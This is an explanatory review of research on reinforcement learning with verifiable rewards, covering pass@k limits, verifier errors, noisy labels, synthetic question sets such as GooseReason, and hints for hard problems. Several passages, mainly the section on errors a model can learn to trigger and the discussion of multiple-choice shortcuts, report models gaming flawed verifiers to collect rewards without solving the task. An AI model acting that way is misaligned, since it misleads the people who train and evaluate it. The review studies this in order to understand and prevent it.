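In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (April 2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues questioned whether RLVR teaches models to solve problems they couldn't solve before. They measured *pass@k*, the share of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in k attempts. The trained models beat their starting models with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the starting models caught up and then did better, in maths, programming and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a benchmark of university-level science and maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter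 starting model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

The same thing happened within a single training run. On 2,000 olympiad-level training questions, accuracy with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts gradually fell. Nearly all the 2024 AIME problems that a trained model could solve were also ones its starting model could solve. Yue and colleagues concluded that training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but that it loses some of the rarer ones.

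With hundreds of attempts, a model can reach a right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on questions where fewer than 5% of attempts succeeded. The starting model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such GSM8K questions, and to five of the six such AIME questions that they could judge clearly. These samples are small, especially for the AIME. The programming results are stronger evidence, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

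A more serious objection is that many of the maths models in the study had trained only on GSM8K and MATH, whose questions are fairly easy for modern models, so there was little need for new methods. This can't be the whole explanation, because the model from *DAPO* trained on harder questions and showed the same crossover. But Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would change the result. ProRL, a 2025 NVIDIA project, trained a model for longer on more varied tasks and reported that it solved some problems the starting model had failed in every attempt. The 2026 paper on curriculum reinforcement learning cited earlier also argues that such training can extend what a model can solve.

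The number of training rollouts per question may account for part of the disagreement. Suppose a starting model solves a question 0.5% of the time. It has a 72% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, so pass@256 will usually count the question as solvable. But Yue and colleagues' controlled runs used groups of eight rollouts, and a group that size contains a success only about 4% of the time. Training will therefore rarely reinforce the solution, and updates from easier questions may make the solution even rarer. When Yue and colleagues used 32 rollouts per question, the trained model's coverage improved slightly, but the starting model still solved more questions at large k.

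They found a different pattern with *distillation*, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's solutions beat its starting model at every number of attempts they tested. Consistent with this, *DeepSeek-R1* reports that a 32-billion-parameter model reached 47.0% on the 2024 AIME after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, while a model of the same size fine-tuned on R1's solutions reached 72.6%.

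If the starting model fails every attempt at a question, its pass rate may be very low or effectively zero. If the rate is very low, more rollouts can eventually produce a correct answer to reward, as can practice on related questions that raises the rate. If it is effectively zero, the model needs other help, such as part of a worked solution. A small model can get this from a larger one, but the strongest model has no stronger model to get it from.

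## Experiments on what wrong labels do to training

DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training depended on answer keys and on verifiers, the programs that compare the model's answers with those keys. Both are sometimes wrong. A *false positive* is a wrong attempt that the verifier marks right, and a *false negative* is a right attempt that it marks wrong. In their October 2026 review, Gupta and Joshi asked how common these errors are and how much they damage training. Studies seem to disagree about the damage. In one, a model learned to reason well with 40% of its rewards reversed, but in another, training collapsed under a verifier that was rarely wrong at the start.

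### Where the errors come from

The stored answer may itself be wrong. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked 600 questions from BIRD, a collection of plain-English requests to be answered with database queries, and had to correct 372 (62%). They chose BIRD because it was known for such errors, so most collections probably have fewer. In HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark, about 11% of the reference solutions are wrong.

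Next, a program has to extract the final answer from the rollout. Changing only the extraction method can move scores on MATH by up to 10 points, according to Gupta and Joshi. They also cite an audit that rewrote reference answers in mathematically equivalent forms and ran them through four configurations of common maths checkers. The strictest configuration accepted 53.8% of the rewrites and the most lenient accepted 95.2%.

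Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, counted how many right answers a checker rejects. They had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each Big-Math question four times, and collected 226,000 answers that a widely used rule-based checker rejected. Two language models then re-examined these answers. Both accepted 87,000 of them (38.5%), which the team counted as right. A manual check of 200 answers found one mistake. The most common causes of the wrong rejections were words in the answer, formatting, and differences of notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

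The 38.5% is a share of rejected answers, whereas the false-negative rate is a share of right answers. Four attempts at each of Big-Math's roughly 251,000 questions make about a million answers. The checker accepted at most about 780,000 of them, so the 87,000 right answers it rejected would be roughly 10% of all the right ones. This rough estimate is close to the 10.4% that another study in the review measured for a rule-based checker on 500 MATH problems. That rule-based checker produced no false positives.

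Rejecting a right answer does the most harm on questions with few right answers. Xu and colleagues trained models on 5,000 hard questions with eight rollouts each. Early in training, the checker found no right answer for about half the questions, while the language models found none for 35%. So about 15% of the questions had at least one right rollout that the model in training couldn't learn from. Having a small model recheck the rejected answers raised average scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step about 6% slower.

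Language models used as verifiers tend to make the opposite error, accepting wrong answers. On the same 500 MATH problems, one model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Some wrong programs also pass software tests, because a finite set of tests can't cover every case.

### Combining the two error rates

Suppose a verifier's errors depend only on whether the attempt is right. A right attempt then earns a reward of 1 with probability 1 − (false-negative rate), and a wrong attempt earns it with probability equal to the false-positive rate. GRPO subtracts the group's mean from every reward, so only the difference between these two probabilities tells right from wrong:

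J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

A perfect verifier has J = 1, and one that guesses at random has J = 0. If J is negative, the verifier rewards wrong attempts more often than right ones.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 25% of the time, and the verifier has a false-positive rate of 20% and a false-negative rate of 10%, so J = 0.7. Right attempts earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.2, so the expected mean reward is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.375. Right attempts average 0.525 above the mean and wrong ones 0.175 below it. With a perfect verifier these distances would be 0.75 and 0.25, so the errors shrink both to 70%. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which the errors raise from about 0.43 to 0.48, leaving about 63% of the original signal. By the same formula, the rule-based checker on the MATH problems has a J of about 0.90 and the language model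 about 0.50.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models how the probability of a wrong answer to a given question changes from one training update to the next. In this model, the direction of change depends only on the sign of J. The probability falls toward zero if J is positive, rises toward one if J is negative, and drifts with no systematic change if J is zero. The size of J affects only the speed, so training at J = 0.5 should take roughly twice as many steps as training at J = 1 but reach the same result.

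They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with random errors added to the test results. They ran each setting five times, with two passes through the data per run. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
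| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the prediction at every level of J. The claim about where training ends is still unconfirmed, because the runs stopped while accuracy was still lower in the noisy ones. Under the theory, that claim doesn't apply to training with a *KL penalty*, a common addition that keeps the model close to its starting point. In that case, the theory predicts that accuracy will settle at a level that depends on J and that more training won't remove the difference.

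The two rows with J = 0.3 differ because false positives did more harm than false negatives. In the theory, the speed of learning is proportional to J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. Consider a question that the model gets right 13% of the time. If the verifier rejects 70% of right answers and all wrong ones, it rewards few answers, and the standard deviation is about 0.19. If it instead accepts 70% of wrong answers and all right ones, most of the rewards go to wrong answers, and the standard deviation is about 0.44. The learning signal is therefore about 2.3 times as strong with the first verifier. This ratio grows as the pass rate falls, so on hard questions a strict verifier is much safer than a lenient one with the same J.

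### Rewards flipped at random

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the reward of every rollout on randomly chosen questions. With 40% of questions reversed, J is only 0.2, yet Qwen-2.5-7B rose from about 5% on MATH-500 to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. At 50%, where J is zero, training failed. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) ran a similar experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model and short programming problems. Reversing 30% of the rollout groups lowered the score by about 2 points, but the estimates are imprecise. At 20%, the confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

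Plesner and colleagues also explain why so much learning survives. Reversing every reward in a group turns each advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

(1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A

When labels are flipped with probability p = 0.4, a fifth of the signal remains, still in the right direction. In the experiments, the flips were redrawn each time a question came up, so the errors tended to cancel over many batches.

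But the model learned less from the noisy rewards than its 72.0% score suggests. In another experiment, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded the use of about 40 stock phrases, such as "first, I need to". That model's score peaked at 70.2% before declining. Compared with that peak, the model trained with correct rewards scored 5.6 points higher, and the one trained with rewards reversed on 40% of questions scored 1.8 points higher.

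Tolerance of wrong labels also depends on the model. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 30% of questions for Llama-3.1-8B, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero, although the theory predicts slow learning at a J of 0.4. They attribute this to the model's weaker reasoning before training. The model did poorly even with correct rewards.

The harm from wrong rewards also depends on whether they are flipped together. Lv and colleagues assumed that flipping the rewards of individual rollouts would do less harm than flipping those of a question's whole group of rollouts, but Plesner and colleagues found the opposite. At a rate of 10%, flipping whole groups lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's best score from 0.900 to 0.891, and flipping individual rollouts lowered it to 0.864, though the last figure comes from two runs. A likely reason is that when all eight rollouts fail, only individual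 flips create a false training signal. Flipping the whole group keeps the rewards equal, so every advantage is still zero. Flipping each reward with a probability of 10% creates at least one false success 57% of the time, and a lone false success gets an advantage of +2.65. Hard questions are therefore the most exposed to this kind of error.

### Answer keys that contain the model's own mistakes

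A wrong label produces the same wrong rewards every time its question comes up, so the errors don't cancel out. Zhu and Kang collected questions that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had answered wrongly and used those wrong answers as labels for training the same model. Compared with training on correct labels, accuracy over five maths benchmarks was 1.5 points lower when 10% of the labels were wrong and 9.8 points lower when all of them were.

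The model already tended to give these answers, so it matched them easily. Its average reward was 149% higher than in training on correct labels. Its solutions became shorter, and it solved fewer problems than before training when given several attempts at each. Its accuracy with a single attempt rose somewhat, which J failed to predict. When every label is wrong, no right answer earns a reward, so J can't be above zero and the theory predicts drift or collapse. However, the model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format, which suggests that formatting accounts for the gain.

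Zhu and Kang found that changing the algorithm didn't make up for wrong labels. With half the labels wrong, they tried five variants of GRPO, including one designed to correct for verifier errors, which they gave the true error rates. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with correct labels. They also trained five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters on the 600 BIRD questions, with either the original or the corrected labels. The corrected labels raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points. For each question, one author had proposed any correction and a second had checked it, which is practical for 600 questions but not for hundreds of thousands.

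### Errors a model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared kinds of error on adding and subtracting strings of decimal numbers, a task where the true answer is always known. Random errors at moderate rates delayed learning but had little effect on final performance. The team then tested *systematic* errors, which depended on some feature of the response. A reasoning model can learn to produce or avoid such a feature, but random errors give it no feature to learn.

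Systematic false negatives mostly caused delays as well, because the models learned to avoid whatever the verifier wrongly rejected. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, one model switched to Chinese and kept improving.

Systematic false positives were much more damaging. If a feature earns a reward even when the answer is wrong, and the model can easily produce it, training makes the feature more common until almost every rollout passes and learning stops. If the feature usually comes with sound work, accuracy rises for a while and then levels off below the level it could have reached. If it usually comes with a worse method, training reinforces that method and accuracy collapses. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% for a run with a correct verifier, 64.3% for one that plateaued and 0.6% for one that collapsed.

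The initial error rate poorly predicted how training would turn out. When Egashira and colleagues used a verifier that accepted any answer within a set distance of the correct one, accuracy levelled off. They then restricted the verifier to accept errors on only one side of the correct answer. Training went worse even though the verifier accepted fewer wrong answers, apparently because the rewarded errors all pushed the model in the same direction.

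When a correct verifier was used at every tenth step, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing a collapse required one at every second step. A small supply of reliable labels can therefore make up for a larger supply of flawed ones in some cases, but a developer would need to know which kind of flaw was present.

Gupta and Joshi reconcile the studies by distinguishing random errors from triggerable ones. Random errors mostly slow learning, while false positives that the model can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse. Wrong answer keys built from the model's own mistakes have an intermediate effect, lowering accuracy steadily as their share grows. The distinction explains most of the disagreement, but not Llama's collapse under random flips. The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models, since 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model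 used one from the Qwen family.

No single error rate is therefore safe. In one study in the review, training with language-model judges that were at most 81% accurate made the reasoner worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. These figures are a rough guide, but even an accurate judge can make consistent errors that the reasoner learns to exploit.

### Why random rewards helped Qwen models

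The reliance on Qwen matters because *Spurious Rewards* (2025) reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. A random reward has J = 0, so the model should learn nothing from it.

The gains didn't carry over to Llama and OLMo2 models, which improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME. Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations. *Spurious Rewards* points to clipping, a limit on how far one update can change the probability of a word. Under random rewards, clipping can strengthen habits that a model already has. This would help Qwen's maths models, which have a useful habit of reasoning in the style of computer code, but not models that lack such a habit.

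A second group of researchers suspects that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 benchmark. Given 60% of the text of each problem, the model could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that the model couldn't have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third group argues that the effect of clipping is too small to matter and that a model's general strength determines the outcome, and reports gains on some models outside the Qwen family. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so the question remains open. The test on the new benchmark seems to be the strongest evidence, since it rules out prior exposure to the problems, which would make any reward look good.

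*Spurious Rewards* also reported that training on wrong labels came within 5 points of training on correct ones. Zhu and Kang re-examined those labels and found that at least 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. The original key had listed only one of several valid answers, or the checker had missed an equivalent form. After they removed those answers, the gap on MATH-500 grew to 9 points. This objection doesn't apply to random rewards, which use no labels. But both disputes weaken any claim that labels are good enough because a Qwen model improved on MATH-500, including any claim based on the 72.0% result with 40% of questions reversed.

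### Harder questions, less reliable checking

Most of these experiments used the same error rate for all questions, but real verifiers make more errors on hard ones. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues had 15 language models judge answers to 4,444 questions in maths, general knowledge and reasoning without the answer key. The same 15 models had attempted each question 64 times, and the team used their average pass rate to sort the questions into four equal groups by difficulty.

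Gupta and Joshi report that the verifiers wrongly rejected 49.0% of right answers to the hardest quarter of questions and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A plausible reason is that a model checking an answer without an answer key tends to solve the problem itself, and when it gets the problem wrong, it rejects answers that differ from its own. Some of the rejections in the hardest quarter may have been justified, because many of the questions were multiple choice and some of the right answers to the hardest ones must have been lucky guesses.

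Zhou and colleagues found no such clear trend with difficulty in the share of wrong answers that the verifiers caught. That share depended more on which model had written the answers, because stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot. It fell from 68% to 17% as the writing model improved. A verifier that rejects 49% of right answers has a J above zero only if it catches more than 49% of wrong ones.

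## ProRL and GooseReason, a worn-out question set and its replacement

A question set with correct labels still wears out, because as training proceeds the model always gets more of the questions right. One example is NVIDIA's ProRL project, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoner for 3,000 steps on about 136,000 questions in maths, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, using more than 20,000 hours of H100 GPU time. *Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) found that only about 25% of the questions were still effective for the finished model. On the rest, the model succeeded in every attempt or failed in every attempt.

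More training on the same questions barely helped. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained the model for another 535 steps, which took about 134 hours on 64 H100s. Its average maths score rose from 61.7 to 62.0 and its programming score from 52.0 to 52.7. Its score on logic puzzles and similar tasks rose at first, then fell back almost to where it had started.

Liu and colleagues blame the plateau on too few attempts per question. When they raised the number from 16 to 512, the share of samples usable for training rose from 41% to 62%. (The 41% is higher than the 25% above, possibly because they had also doubled the limit on answer length.) All the scores then kept rising, and maths reached 63.0. They conclude that the plateau came from the training method and wasn't a fundamental limit. That seems right for part of the plateau, but even with 512 attempts, 38% of the samples were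 unusable, and the run took about 11,000 processor-hours to gain 1.3 points in maths.

A stronger model stopped improving on the same questions much sooner. Lu and colleagues applied ProRL's recipe and data to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model. Its average on six maths benchmarks rose from 68.2% to 71.7% in the first 333 steps. After another 156 steps, it had fallen to 70.4%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had kept improving for more than 2,000 steps.

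The likely reason is that a stronger model starts closer to a perfect score. Suppose a weak model solves a question 30% of the time and a strong one solves it 90% of the time. In 16 rollouts, the weak model almost always produces a mix of right and wrong attempts, and the strong model does so 81% of the time. Once training raises the strong model's solve rate to 98%, that chance drops to 28%, while the weak model still has much more room to improve. The weak model also starts with more questions that it never solves, and some of these become solvable as it improves. The strong model has fewer of them, and a higher proportion probably have wrong answer keys, which training can't fix. Two models don't establish a trend, though, and these two differed in their earlier training as well as in strength.

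### Turning ordinary text into questions

Most explanations on the internet don't end in a short answer that a program can check. *Golden Goose* turns them into multiple-choice questions. The language model GPT-5 reads a text, such as a textbook problem with its worked solution, and removes several consecutive steps that matter to the reasoning. The removed passage becomes the correct option. GPT-5 also writes at least ten *distractors*, wrong alternatives of similar style and length. The model being trained sees the text with a gap and nine options in random order, and the verifier only has to check which option the model chose.

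The team applied this to three collections that earlier projects had mostly left out of RLVR:

- about 600,000 questions and answers from the Art of Problem Solving forum, many of them proofs
- programming problems that had solutions but no tests
- 650,000 questions from nearly 12,000 university textbooks, often with answers several paragraphs long

The resulting dataset, GooseReason-0.7M, has more than 700,000 tasks. About 70% of them were effective for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. That added over 450,000 effective questions, about 13 times as many as the model still had in the ProRL set.

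One published example comes from a chemistry textbook. It asks why ammonia solution turns copper sulfate solution dark blue and forms a precipitate. According to the worked solution, ammonia acts as a weak base and produces hydroxide ions (OH⁻). Three reactions follow, and GPT-5 removed the first. The options include:

- NH₃ + OH⁻ ⇌ NH₂⁻ + H₂O
- NH₃ → NH₄⁺ + e⁻
- NH₃ + H₂O ⇌ NH₄⁺ + OH⁻
- NH₃ + H₂O ⇌ NH₄⁺ + O²⁻

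In the next reaction, copper ions combine with hydroxide, so the missing step has to produce hydroxide. Only the reaction of ammonia with water, which gives NH₄⁺ and OH⁻, does that.

Raw web pages need more preparation. GPT-5 first extracts or summarises a useful passage, or returns nothing if it finds none. Some gaps are easy to fill from the surrounding words, so the team then drops any task that the model to be trained gets right in all 16 attempts. The team judged the forum, programming and textbook questions good enough to skip this filter.

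Lu and colleagues also tried having the model write the missing steps rather than choose them from a list. This requires a second model to judge the answers during training. It failed because the 1.5-billion-parameter model tended to ignore the gap and solve the whole problem from scratch, so it scored zero in every attempt on more than 83% of the maths tasks. With three options, most tasks were too easy, because the model could look for flaws in the two wrong ones. With nine, checking for flaws took long enough, given the limit on answer length, that over 70% of the maths tasks produced a mix of right and wrong attempts.

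### What the new questions added

Lu and colleagues continued training both models with and without the new questions. The table gives the change in average score, in percentage points.

| Model | Subject | Old questions only | With GooseReason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion parameters | Maths | +0.63 | +2.71 |
| | Programming | +0.95 | +2.12 |
| | Science | +0.13 | +3.48 |
| 4 billion parameters | Maths | −1.29 | +2.18 |
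| | Programming | +0.43 | +2.24 |
| | Science | −1.52 | +2.40 |

The comparison is fairer for the smaller model, because both of its runs used about 1,100 processor-hours, whereas the larger model trained for 156 further steps on the old questions and 270 steps with the new ones. The smaller model's 2.7-point gain in maths is also about twice the gain from using 512 rollouts per question, and it took a tenth of the computing, although the two teams may have tested their models a little differently.

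The smaller model gained most in science, where the ProRL set had few questions. But the science benchmark, GPQA Diamond, is itself multiple choice, so practice with the format may account for some of that gain. The maths and programming gains are better evidence, because those benchmarks require the model to produce its own answer.

The same caution applies to a trial in cybersecurity, a field where Lu and colleagues knew of no open RLVR data. They made about 180,000 tasks, mostly from web pages, and trained the 4-billion-parameter model on them for 100 steps. Its average score on three benchmarks rose from 74.6% to 79.0%. Most of the gain came from the multiple-choice test CTI-MCQ, where the score rose by more than 10 points. The other two scores rose by 2.3 and 0.7 points.

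GooseReason helped a stronger model much less. In the later *MagicBeanStalk*, Lu and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b on the released tasks, and its average on eight maths benchmarks rose from 61.2% to 63.1%. Training it instead on effective questions picked from an existing collection raised the average to 67.0%. They did not select GooseReason tasks to suit the larger model, and doing so might have narrowed the gap.

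### Guesses, giveaways and faulty text

A blind guess among nine options is right 11% of the time, and 16 blind guesses include at least one right answer about 85% of the time. A task far beyond the model will therefore usually look effective, so the 70% figure probably overstates how many of the tasks the model can learn from. Lucky guesses shouldn't teach it anything consistent, because the options appear in random order, but they add noise and waste rollouts.

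Elimination is a bigger concern, because a model can get better at it. In the chemistry example, a model can reject two of the wrong options by counting atoms, because their hydrogen atoms don't balance. The sentence before the gap also mentions hydroxide. In most tasks, the right option comes from the original text and GPT-5 wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style could reveal the answer. A model that learned to spot this difference would earn rewards without following the argument, and systematic false positives of this kind do the most damage in training. A simple test would be to show a model the options without the text. The gains on open-answer benchmarks suggest that models didn't come to rely mainly on such shortcuts, at least in runs of this length.

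The method also treats the missing passage as correct, even if it is wrong. Solutions on the Art of Problem Solving forum are occasionally incomplete. The programming problems came from a collection of 1.66 million machine-written questions, and its makers managed to produce tests for only 380,000 of them. *Golden Goose* used questions without tests, so the solutions, written by a language model, are less certain to be right. A distractor can also be correct if GPT-5 happens to write a step equivalent to the missing one.

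GooseReason also relies on GPT-5, which was far stronger than either of the models trained on its tasks. The right option normally comes from the source, so GPT-5 doesn't have to solve the problem, but it does have to write wrong options that fool the model in training. Nobody has shown that a model can write such options for one as strong as itself. When the source is a web page, the right option may come from GPT-5's own summary, so GPT-5's mistakes can end up in the answer key.

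### Programs that compute the answer

A program that generates a problem can often supply the answer too, which removes the risk of a faulty source. For example, it can create an integration problem without integrating anything, by differentiating a function and asking for the original. It can create a Sudoku by filling in a valid grid and blanking out some cells. The checker then accepts any solution that obeys the rules, even one that differs from the original grid.

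In *Reasoning Gym*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) published more than 100 question generators with built-in checkers and adjustable difficulty. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category of task at a time and tested it on others. Training on algorithmic tasks raised its accuracy from 24% to 53% in algebra and from 1% to 23% in geometry. Training on games raised its algebra accuracy by 22 points. But training on algebra or games slightly lowered its accuracy on ARC, a set of grid-pattern puzzles, and training on algebra or logic changed its score on games by less than a point.

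Results on standard benchmarks were also uneven. After training on the generated maths tasks, the Qwen model's score on MATH rose from 48.5% to 58.2%, but a Llama model of similar size gained only 1.1 points. Both gained half a point on GSM8K, which is within the margin of error. Qwen models improve easily on MATH, even when trained with random rewards, so the Llama result may be a better measure of what models learn from the tasks.

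Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, more directly addressed the problem of question sets wearing out. They built 400 *environments* by hand, each a problem generator with its own checker, and raised the difficulty as the model improved. In the sorting environment, the model must sort a list of numbers by reasoning, without running code. It starts with the shortest lists. Whenever it gets at least 90% of attempts right at the hardest current level, the program adds a level with longer lists, and after a while it drops the easiest levels. When the team instead kept the difficulty within a low, fixed range, the environment eventually stopped producing effective questions. A very wide fixed range kept producing some, but most questions were too easy or too hard.

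The variety of environments mattered more than the number of questions. One generator can already produce unlimited questions, yet models trained on 256 environments did better on 50 unseen ones than models trained on 16, 4 or 1. That variety is hard to get without building environments by hand. The team tried having language models write them, but in 2025 the models struggled to design tasks that are easier to check than to solve, though newer models may do better.

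*RLVE* started from the same worn-out 1.5-billion-parameter model as *Golden Goose*. About 1,100 processor-hours of training raised the model's average on six benchmarks in maths, programming and logic by 3.37 points, while 3,600 processor-hours of further training on the old ProRL questions had raised it by 0.49. When Lu and colleagues ran the *RLVE* model on their own benchmarks, it was strong in maths and weaker in programming, and it had gained only 0.62 points in science, compared with 3.48 from GooseReason. The small gain in science is to be expected, because a program can't work out facts about medicine or economics from rules, so questions in these subjects have to come from text or from people.

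Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, dispensed with both human questions and hand-built generators. One model writes programming tasks and also solves them. It proposes a short program and an input, and the computer runs the program to get the output. This makes three kinds of question possible:

- given the program and the input, predict the output
- given the program and the output, find an input that produces it
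- given some inputs and outputs and a short description, write the program, which then has to work on further examples that the model hasn't seen

The model also earns a reward for proposing useful tasks. If it solves its own task in a share s of attempts, the reward is 1 − s, so it earns 0.875 for a task it solves once in eight attempts and 0.5 for one it solves half the time. It earns nothing for a task it always or never solves. This pushes the model to propose questions near the limit of its ability, which get harder as it improves.

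Running the program gives a reliable answer if the program returns the same result every time. The system runs each program twice and rejects it if the results differ. This catches most random programs, but one that returns the result of a coin toss would pass half the time.

Starting from a single trivial program, Qwen2.5-7B-Coder improved its average from 56.6% to 61.6% in programming and from 23.9% to 39.1% in maths. Its programming score matched that of the best comparison model trained on human-made coding questions, which scored 61.3%. Its maths score was below the 45.8% of another model also trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, but on a large set of maths and coding questions. The large maths gain may partly reflect a low starting score, because the ordinary instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 37.0%.

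Larger models gained more, with overall improvements of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 13.2 at 14 billion. This is encouraging for a method meant to work without a stronger teacher. But Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points, so the method seems to depend on how well a model can already program and reason. It also produces only tasks that a computer can run.

### More signal from easy questions

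Questions that have become too easy can still provide a training signal, without being replaced, if the model has to continue from a partial wrong solution. Kim and colleagues found that ordinary training on 2,147 MATH questions the model had nearly mastered achieved almost nothing, so they collected one of the rare wrong solutions to each. They cut each wrong solution at nine points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer from each point. For each question, they kept the cut that brought the success rate closest to 50% and trained the model to continue from there.

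This raised the average over five maths benchmarks from 40.6% to 44.5%, slightly more than training on as many new medium-difficulty questions did. Cutting every wrong solution in half worked nearly as well, at 44.3%, and avoids having to test different cuts. The improvement levelled off after about 600 steps. Collecting new failures from the improved model and training on those brought the average to 45.0%.

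The training made the model better at recovering from mistakes, but it also made the model benefit less from a correct start. When Kim and colleagues gave the original model the first 30% of a wrong solution, its accuracy dropped by 12.0 points. After the training, the drop was 6.5 points. The first 30% of a correct solution raised the original model's accuracy by 20.0 points, but raised the trained model's by only 12.1.

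The method also needs failed attempts, and on about a third of the MATH training questions the model had made no mistake in 128 attempts. That share would be higher for a stronger model, for which the method would be most useful. So far the only evidence comes from one small model in maths.

### Help with questions the model never solves

A hint can help a model solve a question that is otherwise too hard for it. *QuestA* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) took 26,000 maths questions that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had solved at most once in eight attempts, added the first half of a written solution to each, and trained on the result. One question gives a rule about applying a function f repeatedly and asks for the possible values of f(1000). The hint shows that applying f twice returns the original number, that f leaves odd numbers unchanged, and that it either leaves an even number unchanged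 or swaps it with another even number. The model still has to work out which values this allows for f(1000), and the answer key stays the same.

The hint helps so much because it leaves the model with less to find on its own. Suppose a solution requires two insights, and the model has an independent 1% chance of finding each. It will find both about once in 10,000 attempts. If the hint supplies the first, the model will find the second about once in 100 attempts.

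The models improved even when tested without hints. A strong 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 5.3 points on the 2024 AIME and 10.0 points on the 2025 AIME. Across both exams, it also solved two problems that it had previously failed in all 32 attempts. This adds a little to the evidence that training can extend what a model can solve. However, the hints came from solutions by DeepSeek-R1, so some of the new ability may come from R1.

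Training can also give credit for partial progress. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) broke hard questions into chains of sub-questions and kept the answers hidden from the model. A correct sub-answer earns credit only if all the earlier ones are right too, so the model can't collect rewards by guessing later parts. If it gets only the first two of three sub-questions right, it earns a third of the full reward, where ordinary training would give it nothing. This raised Qwen3-8B's average on four maths and science benchmarks to 65.9%, compared with 55.8% for ordinary GRPO on the same source of questions.

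A model may even be able to learn without any help when all its attempts at a question fail. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that failed attempts show more uncertainty near their beginning when a question is about to become solvable, and used this to vary the penalty across failures.

*MagicBeanStalk* uses unsolved questions as patterns for new ones. Lu and colleagues took 98 maths problems that gpt-oss-120b had failed in every attempt, even with enough room to finish its answers. For each problem, they had a stronger model write a simpler subproblem that used some of the same reasoning, then put the subproblem and its worked solution before the original question. Average accuracy on the 98 problems rose from 0% to 46.9%, and gpt-oss-120b solved 78 of them at least once. It received no training in this experiment, so the result shows that it could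 solve most of the problems with the help of a related example, but not that it had learned to solve them.

The full method does involve training. A group of strong models splits each hard problem into as many as three simpler ones, and may split those again. It keeps a split only if giving a weaker model the parts helps it solve the whole. The strong models then write harder versions of the smallest pieces and combine them, level by level, into a new problem structured like the original. The team keeps the new problems that gpt-oss-120b solves in some attempts but not all. Of about 1,250 problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, 74.7% led to at least one usable new problem. Simply asking a strong model for variations worked for 43.8%, and often produced shallow rewrites.

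Training on the new problems raised gpt-oss-120b's average on eight maths benchmarks from 61.2% to 69.8%, with answers limited to 16,000 tokens. Much of this gain seems to come from finishing within the limit, since the trained model led the original by only 1.5 points with 32,000 tokens. On 47 harder competition problems, though, it still led by about 11 points at the longer limit, which looks more like a real gain in ability. The trained model also solved 25.0% of the original 1,250 problems at least once in eight attempts, compared with 9.5% for the untrained model when it tried them again.

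The answers to the new problems are less certain than those from a generator. When three frontier models checked a sample of 150, they unanimously rejected 8.0% of the answers, and at least two of them confirmed only 80.0%. Some of the doubtful answers may be right, since the models can also fail on hard problems.

The strong models don't have to be better than the student at everything. DeepSeek v4 Flash improved from 72.4% to 77.9% on the same problems, although it was tested with only one attempt per question. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strong models that helped write the problems, scored 71.6% under the same answer limit. But the method keeps an original problem only if at least one strong model solves it and matches its known answer.

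## Training on easy questions to handle hard ones

Most ways of helping a model with hard questions require someone to know the answers. Those answers may be unnecessary if what a model learns from easier questions carries over to harder ones, an effect researchers call *easy-to-hard generalisation*.

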